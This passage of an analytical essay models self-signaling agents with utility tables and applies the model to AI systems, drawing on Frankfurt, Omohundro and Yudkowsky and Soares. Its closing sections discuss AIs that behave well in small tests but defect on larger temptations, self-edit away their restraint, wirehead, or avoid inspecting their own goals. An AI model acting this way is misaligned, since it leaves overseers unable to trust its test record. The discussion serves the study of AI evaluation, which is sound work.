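Yudkowsky and Soares also describe two binding commitments that someone might offer a follower of causal theory. She would gladly commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if she could do so before the prediction, because this would make the million dollars more likely. The other commitment is to give up smoking in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but an inborn lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. She would turn that one down, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without changing the lesion. A self-signaler's motive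 works much like the commitment she turns down, since it holds the agent to restraint, which can't make her good.

### What the motive is worth on average

In the two-type example, restraint is worth +1 to a good type and −3 to a bad type, and indulging is worth 0 to both. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that she is good, certainty of being good is worth 4 to her, and she interprets her acts correctly. The moral placebo effect then makes even a bad type show restraint, to keep a self-image worth 3.6.

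Suppose she can delete the motive before any temptation arises. She would still feel pleased or disappointed by what she learned about herself, but the prospect of those feelings would no longer affect what she did. A good type would still show restraint, and a bad type would indulge.

| | Keeps the motive | Deletes the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Good type (90%) | 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Bad type (10%) | −3 + 3.6 = 0.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
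| Average outcome utility | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average diagnostic utility | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Average total | 4.2 | 4.5 |

Deleting the motive raises her total utility by 0.3 on average. Her self-image is worth the same on average either way, because a correct reasoner can't raise her average self-esteem. Her behavior can therefore change only her average outcome utility, which is highest when each type does what it naturally likes. The motive sometimes makes a type do something else, so it can lower her average total utility but never raise it.

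She would therefore delete the motive even though she cares about her self-image as much as ever. This is consistent with Omohundro's argument, because she judges the deletion by her current values and keeps those values afterward. For the same reason, she would not delete the feelings themselves. They are worth 3.6 to her on average, and she loses nothing by keeping them once they have stopped affecting her choices.

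The motive fails this test because an agent who has it compares acts one at a time, as the runner did on a rainy morning. Before any temptation arises, the agent can see that if she would show restraint whatever her type, then even if she is good, her restraint won't prove it. Soares and Fallenstein recommend that agents choose a policy in advance, a rule for what to do in every situation they might meet, and then act on it. A self-signaler who did this would choose to follow her own tastes, so she would have no self-signaling motive to delete.

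This assumes that she decides about the deletion from her probabilities alone. Her hidden type might influence that decision too, as it influences everything else she does. In the table, a good type gains 0.4 from the deletion and a bad type loses 0.6, so a bad type might feel a reluctance she couldn't explain. But if only bad types kept the motive, keeping it would prove that she was bad. She would then have no good self-image left to protect, so she would indulge anyway and gain nothing from having kept the motive.

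### When would it pay to keep it?

The calculation assumes that being 90 percent sure of her goodness is worth 90 percent as much to her as being certain, but many people would rather stay hopeful than find out. Suppose instead that her self-image is worth λ times the square root of the probability she assigns to being good, so that being 90 percent sure is worth about 95 percent as much as certainty. Doubt is then valuable in itself, and the motive preserves it by making both types act alike.

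At λ = 4, the doubt adds about 0.19 to the value of her self-image, raising it from 3.6 to 3.79. She loses 0.3 of outcome utility by keeping the motive, so she does better by about 0.1 if she deletes it. At λ = 10, the doubt adds 0.49, and she gains about 0.19 by keeping the motive. She breaks even at a λ of about 6.2. Dal Bó and Terviö's official, who tries to refuse bribes only if she dislikes risking her self-image, has the same kind of preference.

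The motive can also make up for another fault. Suppose indulging does 5 units of harm later, and the agent ignores this harm when she chooses, as the doctoral student half ignored her future progress. If she deletes the motive, a bad type indulges and suffers the harm, which lowers her average outcome utility to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With the motive it is still 0.6, because nobody indulges. Keeping the motive therefore gains her 0.2, and it would gain her something whenever the harm was greater than the 3 units a bad type loses by not indulging.

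If she takes her acts at face value, she ends up certain that she is good, whichever type she is. Her self-image is then worth 4 instead of 3.6, and after the 0.3 she loses in outcome utility, she gains 0.1 overall. But her chance of being good is still 90 percent. If she wants to be good, and cares about the belief only as a sign of it, the motive lowers her outcome utility and leaves her overconfident. If she wants the belief itself, she should keep the motive. She may never face this question, because an agent who takes her acts at face value doesn't know that she has the motive.

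An agent with full control over her own program would have a better choice in most of these cases, as the last column of this table shows.

| Case | Keeps the motive | Deletes it | Makes a more direct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values doubt, λ = 4 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 4.69 (stops drawing conclusions from her acts) |
| Values doubt, λ = 10 | 10.09 | 9.90 | 10.39 (stops drawing conclusions from her acts) |
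| Ignores a later harm of 5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 (counts the harm when she chooses) |
| Face value, wants to believe she is good | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 (writes the belief into her memory) |

An agent who values doubt about herself can keep all of it if she stops inferring her type from her actions. Each type can then follow its tastes, and her belief stays at 90 percent. An agent who ignores later harm can start taking it into account. This is no better for her than the motive when the harm is 5, since both types should hold back, but it is better when the harm is 2, because a bad type should then indulge and the motive would still stop her.

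The agent might instead change her decision rule. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who values getting fit at $1 million and each day off from the gym at $1,000, and who has to go a few dozen times to get fit. Under causal decision theory, she skips the gym every week, because going this week won't cause her to go next week. Under functional decision theory, she treats this week's decision and next week's as the same decision, so she goes, and she doesn't need favorable evidence about her willpower to keep her resolution.

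An agent who only wants to believe that she is good can most easily do so by writing the belief into her own mind. Omohundro calls the general danger "wireheading," after experiments in which rats with wires in their brains pressed a button for pleasure and ignored food. A chess robot can raise the number in its register of games won, which satisfies it if it wants a high number but not if it wants to win games. Likewise, a self-signaler would be content with a belief she had written in only if she wanted the belief itself, rather than to be good.

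So the motive survives mainly in agents who can delete it but can't make the more direct change. A person might be in that position. She can learn to stop caring what a lapse implies about her, but she can't choose her beliefs or decide to feel the future as vividly as the present.

Other agents can give her another reason to keep the motive. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the point that an agent might gain by adding a taste for revenge to its goals and letting others see it, because they would then be less likely to attack. Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper he wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy on how dealing with other agents could lead an AI to modify its goals. A visible need for self-respect could work the same way. If an employer could see that she had the motive, and would pay her more than 0.3 extra for dependable restraint, she would do better to keep it. Any other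 binding commitment to restraint would give the employer the same assurance, so she has a reason to commit herself, and self-signaling is only one way to do that.

### Becoming the type it wishes to be

Deleting the self-signaling motive would not make a bad type good. An agent who could rewrite her tastes might prefer to make herself good, although the argument for goal preservation suggests that she would refuse to change them.

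In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of wanting to have different wants. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. Frankfurt contrasts two addicts, as described in lecture notes from MIT. The unwilling addict wants not to want the drug but can't resist the craving. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton," has no preference about what he wants. He may want both to take the drug and to avoid it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

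Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* describes a psychologist who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for drugs so that she can understand her patients, but who doesn't want to take any. A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. He held that only beings with such volitions are persons.

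Meta-utility is the value an agent places on having one set of tastes instead of another, so it resembles a second-order desire. Tom, who minds his appetite for affairs whether or not he acts on it, has a second-order desire not to have it. If he had only a second-order volition, he could keep the appetite as long as he always acted on a better desire.

The self-signaling motive may satisfy neither wish. A bad type who shows restraint to reassure herself still has her bad tastes, but her desire for good news about herself outweighs them. If she wanted to act from love of goodness, she hasn't got what she wanted, although nobody could tell this from her conduct.

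Omohundro's chess robot is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, because it wants to play chess but has no view about whether it should want to. It would gain nothing by changing its goal, and the change would make it play less chess. Omohundro allowed an exception for agents whose goals refer to their own goals. His example is a machine that wants its stored utility function to equal zero, and will therefore rewrite it. He considered such a machine obscure and "probably not the sort of system we want to design." But Frankfurt's persons all have desires about their own desires, so it would be normal for people to have this kind of goal, even if it looks odd in a machine.

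The two-type example shows how strong such a desire has to be. Suppose λ now measures how much the agent values being good, and she can overwrite her tastes with those of a good type without first finding out what they are. If she was already good, nothing changes. If she was bad, she becomes good, which is worth λ, but she then shows restraint, which is 3 worse by her old tastes. So she should overwrite her tastes if λ is more than 3. At λ = 4, overwriting is worth 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 on average by her original tastes, compared with 4.5 for only deleting the motive. At λ = 2, overwriting is worth 2.6 and deletion is worth 2.7, so she would leave her tastes alone.

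Overwriting her tastes makes the agent good, so it is no longer self-signaling, which would only give her evidence that she is good. Causal decision theory can therefore recommend it even to someone who would never give up anything for such evidence. It also removes her reason to self-signal, because she already knows what she has written into herself and would learn nothing about it from her next act.

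A defender of goal preservation can reply that the agent hasn't abandoned any goal, because she wanted to be good all along and changed her tastes to suit that wish. That is fair, and the same argument suggests that she would protect the wish itself. She could edit her meta-utility to make herself content with being bad, but by her present standards she would gain nothing, because she would still be bad. The edit would tempt only an agent that judged it by the standards it would have afterward, like an AI with a riggable learning process. But a defender who makes this reply can no longer predict that an agent's tastes will stay as they are. Someone who knows only that a machine protects its deepest goals can't tell which of its other goals will survive.

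Frankfurt would probably see a further advantage in the rewrite. He holds that a person has free will when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College page, he adds that a person can feel the lack of this freedom even when what moves him matches what he wants to be moved by, if he knows that the match "is not his own doing but only a happy chance." An agent who has rewritten herself to be good has produced the match herself, whereas a good type who has never had to change may owe it to chance. It was still luck that the rewritten agent wished to be good in the first place.

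### What can an observer conclude?

An observer learns no more from the agent's restraint than the agent does. If the motive makes both types behave well, the observer should still think her 90 percent likely to be good after she resists a thousand temptations. Without the motive, resisting a single temptation would prove that she is good.

Usually the observer won't know whether an agent has the motive. Suppose half of the good agents and half of the bad ones have it. All the good agents show restraint, but only the bad agents with the motive do, so one act of restraint raises the probability that an agent is good from 90 to about 95 percent. Further acts add no evidence, because the bad agents who showed restraint the first time all have the motive and will show it every time. A long record of restraint is therefore reassuring only to the extent that each new test could have turned out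 differently.

If a temptation is large enough that a bad type loses 5 by resisting it, rather than 3, she will give in even if resisting would prove her good, because that proof is worth only 4. Among 100 agents with the motive, all would resist small temptations, but about 10 would then give in to the larger one. Without the motive, the same 10 would give in to the first small temptation, and an observer could keep them away from larger ones. A developer might therefore want an AI to have the motive if the aim is good behavior today, but not if the aim is to learn which AI to trust with something important.

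Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that good behavior in tests is not enough for high confidence in a powerful system. They mention a program that was supposed to evolve a circuit that produced a regular signal. It would have done so in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Even realistic tests can fail to expose bad self-signalers, because these agents have a reason to pass that has nothing to do with the test's purpose. They needn't be trying to deceive anyone, and they may sincerely hope that they are good.

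An agent's record is even less reliable if the agent can rewrite itself. An agent with a perfect record can work out that its motive does it more harm than good, and delete the motive. If its tastes are bad, it will then give in to the next temptation, even though nobody has tampered with it and its values haven't changed. Another agent with the same record may have replaced its bad tastes with good ones, and it will go on behaving well. An observer could tell the two apart only by inspecting their programs or seeing how they respond to larger temptations. Anyone who relies on an AI's self-respect to restrain it should therefore find out whether the AI can edit that self-respect.

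The agent stays unsure of its own type for the same reason the observer does. As Prelec puts it, "A life of virtue does not guarantee salvation." When every type would do the same thing, Prelec thinks an adviser can skip the usual explanation of what each option would reveal and tell the client to "cut deliberations short and do the right thing." That is sound advice for someone who can learn about herself only by acting, but she won't learn which type she is by following it.

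An agent that can read its own program may be able to learn its goals directly. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely and make their goals explicit, because designers may have buried those goals in a complicated program. In the original two-type example, reading her type before she acts is worth 4.5 to the agent, the same as deleting the motive, because her action can then no longer tell her anything about her type. If she values doubt and λ is 10, reading it is worth only 9.9, and she would rather keep the motive and not look. If an agent could inspect its own goals without using any resources and chose not to, an observer would have some reason to suspect that it was protecting its self-image.
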